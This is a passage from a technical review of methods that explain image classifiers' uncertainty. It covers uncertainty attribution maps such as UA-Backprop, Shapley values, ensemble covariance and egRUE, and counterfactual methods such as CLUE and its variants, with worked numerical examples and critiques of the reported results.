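Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animal faces and human faces with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Among other things, they measured how often the simplified classifier, given only the features from the debate, reproduced the original network's answer. For DenseNet-121 on animal faces it did so 99 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Grad-CAM and 54 percent for LIME under an adapted version of the same test. On human faces the figures were 96, 74 and 59 percent. This is good evidence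 that the features carry the information behind the answer. It is less clear that the order of the debate means anything, because the debate takes place between additional networks with their own training, not within the original classifier.

They also measured consensus, the share of images on which the two sides ended up agreeing. They report that consensus is lower for more "uncertain" models, by which they mean networks with random weights, but their figures only partly support this.

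| Network and images | Normal training | Some labels switched | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, animal faces | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-121, human faces | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, animal faces | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, human faces | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Networks with random weights always reached less consensus than networks trained with 10 percent of the labels switched at random. They reached less consensus than normally trained networks in two cases and more in the other two. Low consensus is therefore not a reliable sign of uncertainty, and a network with random weights is a poor model of a trained network classifying a difficult picture. Kori and colleagues describe the 2019 insecurities as a static counterpart to their exchanges, but don't compare the two experimentally. Such a comparison would need fine-grained classes like the bird species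 in CUB200.

None of these papers reports testing its method on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. Kori and colleagues list transformers as future work. GALORE's multiplication would run on a transformer with little change, because the patches also form a grid. But after several rounds of exchange, the activations at the tail's position may contain information about the head, so a bright cell there would be weaker evidence that the tail itself is what the two species share.

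## Tracing an uncertainty score back to pixels

Deliberative explanations multiply a map of the uncertainty score by other factors, while an uncertainty attribution shows that map on its own. It divides the score among the pixels, so bright patches mark the parts of the image that raised the classifier's uncertainty, regardless of which classes were competing. Some of these methods can also explain epistemic uncertainty, which a single network's class maps don't contain. But uncertainty scores behave differently from class scores, so a method that gives a sensible heatmap for the class "Cardinal" can give a blank or misleading one for the uncertainty about that class.

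### Why the plain gradient of entropy fails

The obvious recipe is to measure how fast the entropy changes with each pixel. For a network choosing between two classes, let $z$ be the gap between the two raw scores and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the first class. With entropy in nats, the gradient for pixel $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = -z\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

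The factor $z\,p(1-p)$ is the same for every pixel and depends only on how sure the network is. It is 0.21 at $p = 0.76$, 0.05 at 0.99, 0.02 at 0.52, and zero at an exact tie. The map is therefore blank when the network is most uncertain, because entropy is at its peak there and a tiny change to the pixels hardly affects it. The same happens with more classes when all are equally likely.

Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 makes a near-tie bright again, but since every pixel is multiplied by the same factor, the result is just the ordinary gradient map of the class, possibly with its sign reversed. With one network and two classes, the gradient of entropy therefore adds no information about doubt to the class map. It can add some only with three or more classes or with several networks.

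Even then the maps tend to be noisy. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that plain gradients of uncertainty gave scattered specks, which they attribute partly to the small size of the scores. Smoothing helps somewhat. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture (50 in their tests). They also tested integrated gradients, using 100 steps from a white picture. The values in the integrated gradients map add up to the uncertainty score only if the network's uncertainty about the starting picture is zero, which is not guaranteed for a white picture.

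### Passing the score backwards in shares

The same paper proposes UA-Backprop, which splits the uncertainty score into shares and passes them backwards through the ensemble in three steps, without differentiating the entropy.

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is already a sum with one term per class, so class $i$ simply keeps its own term.
2. Divide each class's share among the raw scores that produced its probability.
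3. Divide each raw score's share among the pixels, in proportion to a heatmap for that score, and average over the networks.

The earlier example, in which two networks give Cardinal 0.95 and 0.57, illustrates the first step. Cardinal accounts for 0.024 of their 0.110 nats of epistemic uncertainty, and Summer Tanager accounts for 0.086. Toure and Stephens approximate these exact values with their per-class shares.

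The second step is needed because every probability depends on every raw score. The fraction of class $j$'s share that goes to the raw score of class $i$ is

$$c_{j\to i} = \frac{e^{(\delta_{ij}-g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\delta_{jk}-g_k)/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. The practitioner chooses $\tau$, and the choice matters. With 0.55, the setting for colour pictures, the first network passes 55 percent of Cardinal's share to the Cardinal score and 45 percent to the score for Summer Tanager. With 0.08, the setting for handwritten digits, it would pass 78 percent to Cardinal.

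For the third step, Wang, Joshi and colleagues used FullGrad, which adds the effects of the network's constant terms to gradient times input. They took absolute values and rescaled each heatmap so that its pixels sum to 1.

The values in the finished map always add up to the uncertainty score, a property called completeness. This follows from the rescaling alone, so it isn't evidence that the map is right. A random heatmap in the third step would also produce a complete map. Because all the values are positive, the map can't show parts of the picture that reduced the uncertainty. The map is also a weighted mixture of class heatmaps, so it probably shares their weakness on closely related species, whose heatmaps look much alike.

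The most direct test added a source of uncertainty at a known location. The researchers pasted a 10 by 10 pixel patch from a training picture into 32 by 32 pixel test pictures and kept the 200 pictures whose uncertainty rose most. They then compared the patch with the 10 by 10 square that had the highest average in UA-Backprop's epistemic map. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, averaged 0.311 over three datasets. FullGrad applied directly to the uncertainty reached 0.289, the plain gradient reached 0.169, and two randomly placed squares would average about 0.09. UA-Backprop therefore locates the patches better than chance, but most of that success comes from FullGrad. UA-Backprop's square overlapped the patch by more than half in only 26 percent of the pictures.

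UA-Backprop can explain total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. On handwritten digits, the aleatoric maps mostly marked the edges of the strokes, and the total maps looked much the same because aleatoric uncertainty was much larger than epistemic uncertainty. A separate epistemic map is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the training data.

### Learning which regions to blur

Two of the same researchers later argued that gradients describe only tiny changes to a picture and can miss what a larger change would do. Wang, Biswas and Ji, in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, search instead for a small region that lowers the uncertainty when they blur it:

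$$\min_{M}\; U\big((1-M)\odot x + M\odot \hat x\big) + \lambda\,\lVert M\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\hat x$ is a blurred copy, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 where the blurred copy replaces the original and 0 elsewhere. The last term penalises large masks, which keeps irrelevant background out of the mask.

The usual way to explain a prediction is to cover a region of the picture with a plain colour. The researchers report that this always raises the uncertainty, even when the covered region was its source, so their method uses a blur and learns its strength for each picture. To keep the mask readable, the method chooses among whole segments supplied by the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects. It gives each segment a probability of belonging to the mask, because probabilities can be adjusted gradually, unlike yes-or-no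 choices. At each step it draws an almost binary mask from these probabilities and adjusts them according to the result.

The search finds something different from a deliberative explanation. If the invented values in the earlier four-cell example are contributions to the raw scores, Cardinal totals 2.0 and Summer Tanager 2.1, which is nearly a tie. Removing the red breast, the strongest insecurity, leaves Cardinal at 1.1 and Summer Tanager at 1.3, so the doubt remains. Removing the bill leaves 1.8 against 1.2 in favour of Cardinal, and removing the crest leaves 1.2 against 1.8 in favour of Summer Tanager. The mask would therefore select the crest or the bill, not the breast. Neither would score better than the other, because the objective rewards certainty whether or not the resulting label is correct.

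In their supplement, Wang, Biswas and Ji repeat the planted-region test with total uncertainty. A version that works on individual pixels reached overlaps of 0.380 on CIFAR-10 and 0.560 on CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny colour photographs, compared with 0.271 and 0.360 for UA-Backprop. On SVHN, which contains house numbers, it reached 0.370, beating UA-Backprop's 0.336 but not KernelSHAP's 0.382. KernelSHAP blurs random sets of pixels and fits a linear model to the results. Five of the seven methods have exactly the same detection rate on CIFAR-100, 0.250, which looks odd.

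Using segments raised the overlap to 0.750 on CIFAR-100 and 0.829 on SVHN. Some of this gain probably comes from the segmentation program, since a pasted square has sharp edges that are easy to outline. Real problems are often harder to segment. On a photograph of a bicycle without a seat, the method failed because the missing seat had no segment. Blurring would not have helped much anyway, since the problem was a missing part. The method also works poorly when the uncertainty is already low, because no blur makes much difference.

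Its tests covered a wider range of pictures and networks than those of UA-Backprop. One used PartImageNet, a set of larger photographs, and a classifier built on the vision transformer DINOv2. For a photograph of a centaur that the classifier had labelled "Quadruped", the map marked both the human head and the horse's body.

### Shapley values for entropy

Blurring one region at a time can miss doubt that arises only from a combination of parts. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, consider every combination. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, treat the parts of the input as the players and the entropy as the payoff. If $v(S)$ is the entropy when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible, part $j$ out of $d$ parts receives

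$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in entropy when part $j$ becomes visible, over all the orders in which the parts could appear.

Suppose the entropy is 0.5 bits with both crest and bill hidden, 0.2 with only the crest visible, 0.3 with only the bill visible, and 0.8 with both visible. Each part alone makes the network more certain, but the two parts point to different species. The crest lowers the entropy by 0.3 if it appears first and raises it by 0.5 if it appears second. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.1. The bill's is 0.2. The two values add up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.8. GALORE's product would suppress this conflict.

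To hide part of a picture, the method replaces it with material from other pictures. It can then average the predictions over these replacements and take the entropy of the result, or take the entropy of each prediction and average those. If a network is always certain and predicts two classes equally often, hiding the whole picture gives 1 bit the first way and 0 the second. Watson and colleagues used the second way in their experiments. The values for a picture's parts then add up to the entropy of its prediction minus the average entropy over all pictures, so a negative value marks a part that made the network more certain.

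The method works with any classifier and can explain total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, although separating the kinds requires an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. The main obstacle is the number of combinations, which exceeds 500 billion with 40 parts. A sample of about 0.1 percent of the combinations covers half of the total weight in the formula, but covering 90 percent of the weight takes more than half of the combinations. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, too many to compute exact values, so the researchers used a faster approximation called DeepSHAP. Grouping the pixels into 12 regions would leave only 4,096 combinations, which seems better for anyone who wants values close to the definition.

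The evidence on images is limited. Watson and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of similar digits (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9) and judged the maps by eye. The upper loop of a 9 and the hook of a 7 lowered epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 raised it. These results are plausible, but many wrong maps of handwritten digits would also look plausible. The tests on tables of medical and sonar measurements were more convincing because the researchers added noise to one column and the method attributed the excess entropy to that column.

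### The covariance of the members' heatmaps

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) replace entropy with a simpler measure, the variance of an ensemble's outputs. They compute an ordinary heatmap for each member of the ensemble and derive the uncertainty map from how those heatmaps vary together.

The derivation takes three lines of algebra. Let $y_m$ be the output of member $m$, and suppose that its heatmap splits this output completely among the pixels, so that $y_m = \sum_i R_{im}$. The average output $\bar y$ is then the sum of the average contributions $\bar R_i$. Subtracting the averages, squaring, and averaging over the $M$ members gives

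$$\begin{aligned} s^2 &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big(\sum_i (R_{im}-\bar R_i)\Big)^2 \\ &= \sum_i\sum_j \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (R_{im}-\bar R_i)(R_{jm}-\bar R_j) \\ &= \sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j) \end{aligned}$$

The variance of the output is therefore the sum of all entries in the covariance matrix of the contributions. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one pixel's contribution. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two pixels' contributions, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together from member to member and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

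A matrix with one row per pixel is too large to display, so the user needs one number per pixel. The user can keep only the diagonal or add up each row, which splits every shared entry equally between its two pixels. Three ensembles, each with three members and two features, show how much this choice affects the result.

| Contributions in the three members | Outputs | Variance of the output | Diagonal | Row sums |
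|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (2, 3), (2, 5) | 3, 5, 7 | 2.67 | 0 and 2.67 | 0 and 2.67 |
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0 and 0 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | 2, 4, 6 | 2.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 1.33 |

In the first ensemble, the first feature adds 2 to every member's output, so an ordinary heatmap would show it as strong support for the prediction. Because this contribution is the same in every member, all the variance comes from the second feature, and an uncertainty map should attribute the uncertainty to that feature alone.

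In the second ensemble, the members disagree about which feature matters but always reach the same output, so there is no uncertainty to explain. The covariance between the features is −0.67 and appears twice in the matrix, so it cancels the two diagonal variances of 0.67. A display that showed only the diagonal would wrongly mark both features as uncertain. In the third ensemble, the diagonal understates the uncertainty, accounting for only half of the variance.

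Row sums are correct in all three cases, but they aren't new. A pixel's row sum is the covariance between its contribution and the output. If the heatmaps use gradient times input and add up to the output, multiplying the plain gradient of $s^2$ by the pixel's value gives exactly twice this covariance, so this one-line computation ranks the pixels the same way. The results of Bley and colleagues fit this, as the two approaches had nearly identical average scores (0.343 and 0.338) in tests that removed the top-ranked features from tables of numbers.

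In the same tests, the diagonal had the best average score, 0.269 (lower is better), when the heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output backwards through the network and splits it at every unit among the units that fed it. Row sums from the same heatmaps scored 0.284. The researchers suggest that the shared entries are accurate only near the original input and become unreliable as a test removes more features. This explanation is reasonable, but the diagonal can still mislead. A simple precaution is to compare the diagonal's sum with the actual variance. If the sum is much larger, as in the second ensemble, the members' disagreements mostly cancel, and the map overstates the uncertainty.

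Another precaution for images is to add up each member's contributions within a region, such as the head or a wing, before computing the covariance. The derivation also holds for regions. This removes cancellation within a region, and a matrix for ten regions is small enough to print in full. The shared entries can also be informative. In a forecast of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, the strongest shared entries around midnight linked high renewable production with low demand. This led the researchers to consider the gap between the two, which power traders already use and which wasn't among the inputs.

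The main image demonstration used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and ensembles of five VGG16 networks trained either without pictures of eyeglasses or without pictures of hats. The diagonal maps placed much of the uncertainty on the item left out of training, and less of it there after the networks were trained further on the omitted pictures.

The method explains disagreement between members, so it addresses epistemic uncertainty. If every member gives a picture 0.5 for each of two classes, the variance is zero, even if the picture is ambiguous. All the row sums are then zero too, and any nonzero diagonal entries reflect disagreement that cancels out.

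### When variance between explanations explains the variance

Many researchers read variation between heatmaps differently, as a sign that the heatmaps are unreliable. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, set out when it can also count as an explanation of the classifier's uncertainty:

- The uncertainty score must be the variance of the members' outputs. Entropy doesn't qualify.
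- The explanation method must be linear in the output, so that the heatmap of a sum is the sum of the heatmaps.
- The contributions must add up to the output.
- The method must be deterministic, so that the same network and picture always give the same heatmap.

Schiller and colleagues name layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients as methods that qualify. However, the contributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the blank reference. If the members disagree about the reference, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the variance of that difference instead of the variance of the prediction. Gradient times input has a similar problem because it leaves out the network's constant terms.

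LIME and the sampling-based versions of SHAP don't qualify, because they hide random parts of the picture and estimate each contribution from the results. Running them twice on the same network and picture therefore gives two different heatmaps. Suppose the true contribution of a feature is 2 in every ensemble member, but sampling error turns it into 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3. The variance across members is then 0.06 instead of zero, so the map shows disagreement about a feature on which the members agree. Even an ensemble of three identical networks, whose outputs never differ, would produce an uncertainty map this way.

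More samples shrink this error but don't remove it. Using the same random samples for every member should work better with KernelSHAP, because its calculation is linear once the samples are fixed. This doesn't fix LIME in general, since common versions also select a few features for each network, which isn't a linear step. Practitioners who must use a sampling method can at least run it several times on one member. The spread between those runs shows how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the explainer. A method that meets all four conditions still has the problem of the second ensemble, because Schiller and colleagues also keep only the diagonal.

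### Weighting what a network can't reconstruct

The newest of these methods needs no ensemble. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, add a decoder to the classifier, a second network that tries to rebuild the picture from the classifier's internal summary of it. The decoder learns from the training pictures, so it should rebuild familiar material well and unfamiliar material badly. Their score, egRUE, weights the error at each pixel by that pixel's importance to the prediction:

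$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j |x_j - \hat x_j|\;\omega_j, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt picture, and $\phi_j$ is pixel $j$'s attribution for the prediction, computed with training pictures as references. Each term of the sum is one pixel's value in the map, so the map's values add up to the score.

Suppose an image shows a white blood cell next to another cell. The decoder's error is 0.4 on the nucleus, 0.8 on the neighbouring cell and 0.1 on the background, and the importance weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Without the weights, the neighbouring cell accounts for 62 percent of the total error. Multiplying each error by its weight gives contributions of 0.28, 0.08 and 0.02, so the nucleus now accounts for 74 percent. The published examples show the same effect. On a misclassified immature white cell, the unweighted map covered every cell in view, while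 egRUE concentrated on the unusual shape of the nucleus. Five medical experts have also judged such maps in a small study.

To test error detection, the researchers measured the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. On retinal scans egRUE reached 0.786, compared with 0.757 for an ensemble, and on blood cells it reached 0.930. However, both test sets included added pictures from other sources. Half of the blood cells came from a second collection, and egRUE separated the two collections almost perfectly (0.997, against 0.847 for the ensemble). If the classifier made most of its mistakes on the second collection, a score that separates the collections would also pick out the mistakes. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well egRUE detects errors on pictures from the classifier's training source. On bone marrow cells of kinds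 missing from the training classes, egRUE and the ensemble performed about the same (0.946 and 0.943).

Speed is a clearer advantage. Scoring one picture took 0.0020 seconds, compared with 0.0103 for the ensemble and 0.0125 for Monte Carlo dropout. Plain entropy was faster, at 0.0013 seconds.

The paper also proves that, for a network with only linear, invertible layers, the prediction error lies between two fixed multiples of the egRUE score. This bound would rule out confident errors, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for image classifiers, which apply nonlinear functions at nearly every layer and discard most of the information in the image.

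The egRUE score is closest to a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although it doesn't measure disagreement. A sharp photograph of a familiar bird that could belong to either of two species should be easy to rebuild, so it would get a low score despite real doubt about the label. The egRUE map explains only the egRUE score, so a display that printed the entropy next to the map would show a number that the map doesn't explain.

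### Choosing among the methods

None of these methods requires changing an existing classifier, but several require training something in addition to it.

| Method | What it needs | Computation for one picture | Uncertainty it explains | Pictures used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | An ensemble and two hand-chosen settings | One backward pass, 0.34 to 0.46 seconds | Total, aleatoric or epistemic | Digits, house numbers, tiny photographs |
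| Learned blur | An ensemble, two settings and preferably a segmentation program | 72 to 181 steps on average, each through all five networks | Total, aleatoric or epistemic | House numbers, tiny photographs, larger photographs of objects |
| Shapley values | Any classifier, plus an ensemble or dropout to separate the kinds | Doubles with every added part if exact | Total, aleatoric or epistemic | Pairs of similar digits |
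| Covariance | An ensemble or dropout, and a heatmap method that meets the conditions | One heatmap per member | Disagreement between members | Celebrity faces, digits |
| egRUE | A decoder trained on the training pictures | 0.0020 seconds for the score | Unfamiliar material | Retinal scans, blood cells |

Roberts and colleagues complained in 2025 that nearly all tests of uncertainty attribution used small pictures such as MNIST and CIFAR, with the celebrity faces as the only exception. Their list left out the learned-blur method, which had already used larger photographs, and egRUE has since added medical images. The methods still have not been tested on fine-grained classes such as the birds in CUB200, where annotated parts would let researchers check whether the maps find the features that separate two species.

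The covariance method is probably the best place to start for someone who already has an ensemble. It takes little more computation than the heatmaps themselves, its arithmetic is exact when the conditions hold, and comparing the diagonal with the row sums reveals its main failure. It is unsuitable for images on which every member's prediction is uncertain. For those images, UA-Backprop's aleatoric map is a quick alternative, and Shapley values over a dozen regions are slower but can show which parts conflict.

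## Showing what change would settle the prediction

A counterfactual explanation shows an altered picture on which the classifier is confident, and the difference from the original is the explanation. An uncertainty attribution marks part of a picture but doesn't show what that part would have to look like for the uncertainty to go away. This matters most when something is missing, as with the bicycle's seat. No blur could restore the seat, but a counterfactual explanation could in principle add one.

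### Searching for a more certain picture

Adjusting the pixels just to lower the entropy is not a good way to find such a picture. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a handwritten digit. A step in the direction that lowers the entropy fastest produces a noisy picture. The classifier is now certain, but a person can't tell from the noise what was wrong with the digit.

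Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), considers only pictures that a generative model can draw. They used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into a picture. Because the decoder learned from real digits, a small change to the code tends to bend or lengthen a stroke instead of scattering specks. CLUE looks for the code $z$ with the lowest cost:

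$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(f(\mu(z))\big) + \lambda_x \lVert \mu(z) - x_0 \rVert_1 + \lambda_y\, d_y\big(f(\mu(z)), f(x_0)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original, $\mu(z)$ is the decoder's picture and $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities. Each term has its own job:

- The entropy $H$ rewards certainty. Any other smooth uncertainty score can take its place, including the epistemic part alone.
- The distance adds up the absolute changes in all the pixels. It keeps the new picture close to the original and favours changing few pixels.
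- The term $d_y$ penalises changes to the predicted probabilities. Antorán and colleagues set $\lambda_y$ to zero in their main experiments, which leaves the search free to change the label.

The search starts from the original image's code. In each of at most 35 steps, it decodes the code into a picture, classifies the picture, and adjusts the code to lower the loss. The display then subtracts the original from the result and multiplies each pixel's difference by its absolute value. A difference of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while one of 0.8 becomes 0.64, so the small errors that an autoencoder makes everywhere become hard to see. The multiplication keeps the sign, so the display can use one colour for added ink and another for removed ink.

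Suppose a classifier gives an image of a digit a 0.6 probability of being a "4" and a 0.4 probability of being a "9", and the search can choose between two altered versions of the image. The numbers are invented, and the distances already include the weight $\lambda_x$.

| Picture | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
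| Small change to one stroke | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Full redraw | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The small change has the lowest total of entropy and weighted distance. The redraw makes the classifier a little more certain than the small change does, but its total is higher than that of the unchanged digit. The ranking depends on the weight. With a quarter of the weight, the totals would be 0.36 for the small change and 0.31 for the redraw, so the redraw would be chosen. With more than about 2.3 times the weight, the original would have the lowest total and the display would be blank. Antorán and colleagues chose $\lambda_x$ separately for each dataset so that entropy and distance were of similar size.

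The cost doesn't depend on whether the new label is right. A stroke that changed the prediction to a confident "9" at a distance of 0.30 would also have a cost of 0.59.

### How well CLUE removes real ambiguity

A fall in the classifier's entropy could reflect a clearer digit or a quirk of the classifier. Telling them apart requires the true class probabilities of the altered picture, which no real dataset supplies. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained another generative model on real data and treated it as the ground truth. They trained the classifier and CLUE's autoencoder on artificial examples drawn from this model, then ran CLUE on new examples on which the classifier was uncertain. The ground-truth model supplied the true class probabilities for the altered versions. The researchers then measured how far the true entropy fell for aleatoric uncertainty and how far the classifier's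 error fell for epistemic uncertainty.

"Getting a CLUE" compares CLUE with a single step along the gradient and with U-FIDO, which replaces selected parts of the input with what a generative model expects there. The score combines how much uncertainty a method removes with how close the changed input stays to the original, and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A second score replaces closeness with plausibility under the truth model. MNIST is the only image dataset in the comparison.

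| Method on MNIST | Epistemic, closeness | Aleatoric, closeness | Epistemic, plausibility | Aleatoric, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| U-FIDO | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Single gradient step | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

CLUE clearly led on digits but did less well on the other four datasets, which were tables with 4 to 23 columns. Over all five datasets and both kinds of uncertainty, it had the best closeness score in four of ten comparisons and tied in one. The researchers write that it came first for plausibility in eight of ten, but their figures show six wins and a tie. The researchers suggest that searching among codes instead of raw inputs helps most when there are many inputs, which fits the results.

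The set-up probably favours CLUE somewhat. The artificial digits came from a type of autoencoder, so another autoencoder should model them unusually well, though the researchers report similar results on real data. CLUE's main study with people used tabular data rather than images.

### One picture, many ways to settle it

An ambiguous image is usually close to more than one image that the classifier would label confidently. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, give the example of an uncertain 7 that lies close to both a clear 7 and a clear 9. If the display shows only the 9, the viewer will think the digit was nearly a 9 and won't learn that it was also close to a clear 7. Antorán and colleagues had suggested repeating the search from slightly different starting codes, but those searches can all end in the same small region or far from the original.

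δ-CLUE limits the search to codes within a distance δ of the original's code. It starts from many points inside this ball, pulls the search back to the surface whenever it leaves, and keeps only results whose uncertainty is below a threshold. Since the ball already keeps the results nearby, the distance term becomes optional. Ley and colleagues tried radii from 0.5 to 3.5 on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set. Small balls typically contained only one class. Larger balls contained more classes and more confident pictures, but those pictures were further from the original. For one digit, the search found a 2, a 4 and a 9, and the 2 reached lower uncertainty than the others for the same amount of change. Such a ranking tells the viewer which reading of the digit needs the least correction.

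Many of these searches end in nearly the same picture. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) therefore introduces ∇-CLUE, which searches for ten pictures at once and rewards sets whose codes lie far apart. It needed fewer pictures than δ-CLUE to achieve the same variety, and the average uncertainty rose only slightly.

The same paper's GLAM-CLUE replaces the search with a learned translation. It takes all the uncertain 4s in the training data and finds one list of numbers to add to their codes so that the decoded pictures resemble confident 4s. Every new uncertain 4 then gets the same shift:

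$$z_{\text{certain}} = z_{\text{uncertain}} + \theta_{4 \to 4}$$

Other pairs of groups, such as uncertain 4s and confident 9s, would get their own $\theta$. Finding the shift took 17.6 seconds on average. After that, each picture took 0.0238 seconds, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. The shift worked better when learned from finished CLUE pictures than from ordinary confident digits, but producing those pictures takes extra time.

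The classifier still labelled 98 percent of the shifted 4s as 4, compared with 87 percent of CLUE's results. But CLUE may turn a 4 into a 9 because the nearest picture the classifier is confident about is a 9, which a viewer would want to know. A shared shift can't show this because its target is fixed in advance. It is more useful for summarising what uncertain 4s have in common, such as an unclosed loop or a short stem, than for explaining any one of them.

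All of this work used simple pictures, namely MNIST digits and, in the longer paper, computer-drawn symbols. Ley and colleagues left colour photographs and faces to future work. Those would need a different distance term, because the current one compares pictures pixel by pixel. The team found that moving a digit by only five pixels makes it count as very different. The same would happen with a photograph of a bird if the bird shifted slightly on its branch.

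### How much of the change comes from the generator

CLUE's display mixes changes that lower the classifier's uncertainty with changes that the autoencoder makes because it can't reproduce the original. Antorán and colleagues tested this by shrinking the autoencoder. With a small one, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit made the classifier much more certain before the search began, because the autoencoder had replaced an odd digit with a more typical one. Larger autoencoders preserved more of the uncertainty, and their explanations reached the same final entropy while changing less of the picture.

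A practitioner can check how much the autoencoder's copying contributes by measuring the prediction's entropy for the original, the decoded copy and the final picture. Suppose the values are 0.97, 0.50 and 0.29 bits. Copying then accounts for 0.47 of the 0.68-bit fall, so the displayed difference between the original and the final picture would mostly show what the autoencoder can't reproduce. Comparing the final picture with the decoded copy instead would isolate the search's changes, but it can't recover the source of uncertainty that copying removed.

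Wang and colleagues, who developed the egRUE score, raise a more basic objection to using the generator in medicine. They argue that CLUE generates new inputs that the classifier is certain about, whereas doctors need to know which features of the actual clinical image made the classifier uncertain. They say that egRUE stays faithful to patient data because it avoids auxiliary generative models, but this is only partly true, since its map depends on what its own decoder can rebuild. egRUE does draw the map on the patient's own scan, so there is no invented scan to mistake for a real one.

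*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) makes the more serious complaint that such methods explain one black box with another. A new bright spot in a generated scan may reflect what the classifier responds to or what the generator has learned to draw.

Their alternative edits the scan without a generator. For a brain scan that the classifier labels "no tumour", it proceeds as follows:

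1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour".
2. Look up the smallest set of pixels in that scan that suffices for the "tumour" label. A tool called ReX computes these sets beforehand by covering parts of each scan and checking the label.
3. Place a small rectangle over the same location in the original scan.
4. Move the pixel values under the rectangle step by step towards values from that set, and classify the scan after each step.
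5. If the label never changes, try a larger rectangle.

A doctor can also choose the location. The procedure gives the same result every time, and each edit has a known source. Kelly and colleagues ran it on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, and report that it changed labels while staying closer to the originals than generative methods did. The new pixel values come from another patient's scan, and the result needn't look like a real tumour. The researchers accept this because they aim to audit the classifier, and an auditor should know if a medically meaningless smudge produces a diagnosis of "tumour".

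The procedure stops as soon as the label changes, so the edited scan probably lies just past the point where the two classes tie, and the classifier may be less certain about it than about the original. To show what would settle the prediction, the procedure would have to continue until the prediction's entropy fell below a threshold.

### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's uncertainty

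The weakness of small autoencoders suggests using a stronger generator. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many steps, and they can produce detailed photographs. They can also take directions from a classifier. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) gives the rule:

$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \gamma\, \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell\big(f(x_t), y\big)$$

After each denoising step, the rule shifts the picture slightly in the direction that lowers a chosen loss $\ell$, with strength $\gamma$. One of the losses in that work pushes towards high uncertainty, to produce pictures that are hard for the network and possibly for people. Using CLUE's cost as the loss would instead push towards a picture close to the original that the network classifies confidently.

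Recent diffusion work on explanations mostly has a related goal, to reach a chosen class with high confidence. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a heatmap to find the region that needs changing, then combine the classifier's gradient there with a diffusion model, which keeps the edit local. *MedDiME* (2026) applies classifier guidance to medical images of 512 by 512 pixels and leaves higher resolutions, which would capture finer structures, to future work. Running such a method once for each of the two likeliest classes would give a set similar to δ-CLUE's, with one image that settles the prediction for each class. The user would have to name the classes, whereas CLUE finds them automatically.

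*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) points out that ordinary classifiers are often far too confident about half-finished pictures that still lack fine detail. Minimising entropy directly would therefore provide almost no gradient to guide the early steps. The paper gives the classifier an estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy one, which should help but may not be enough.

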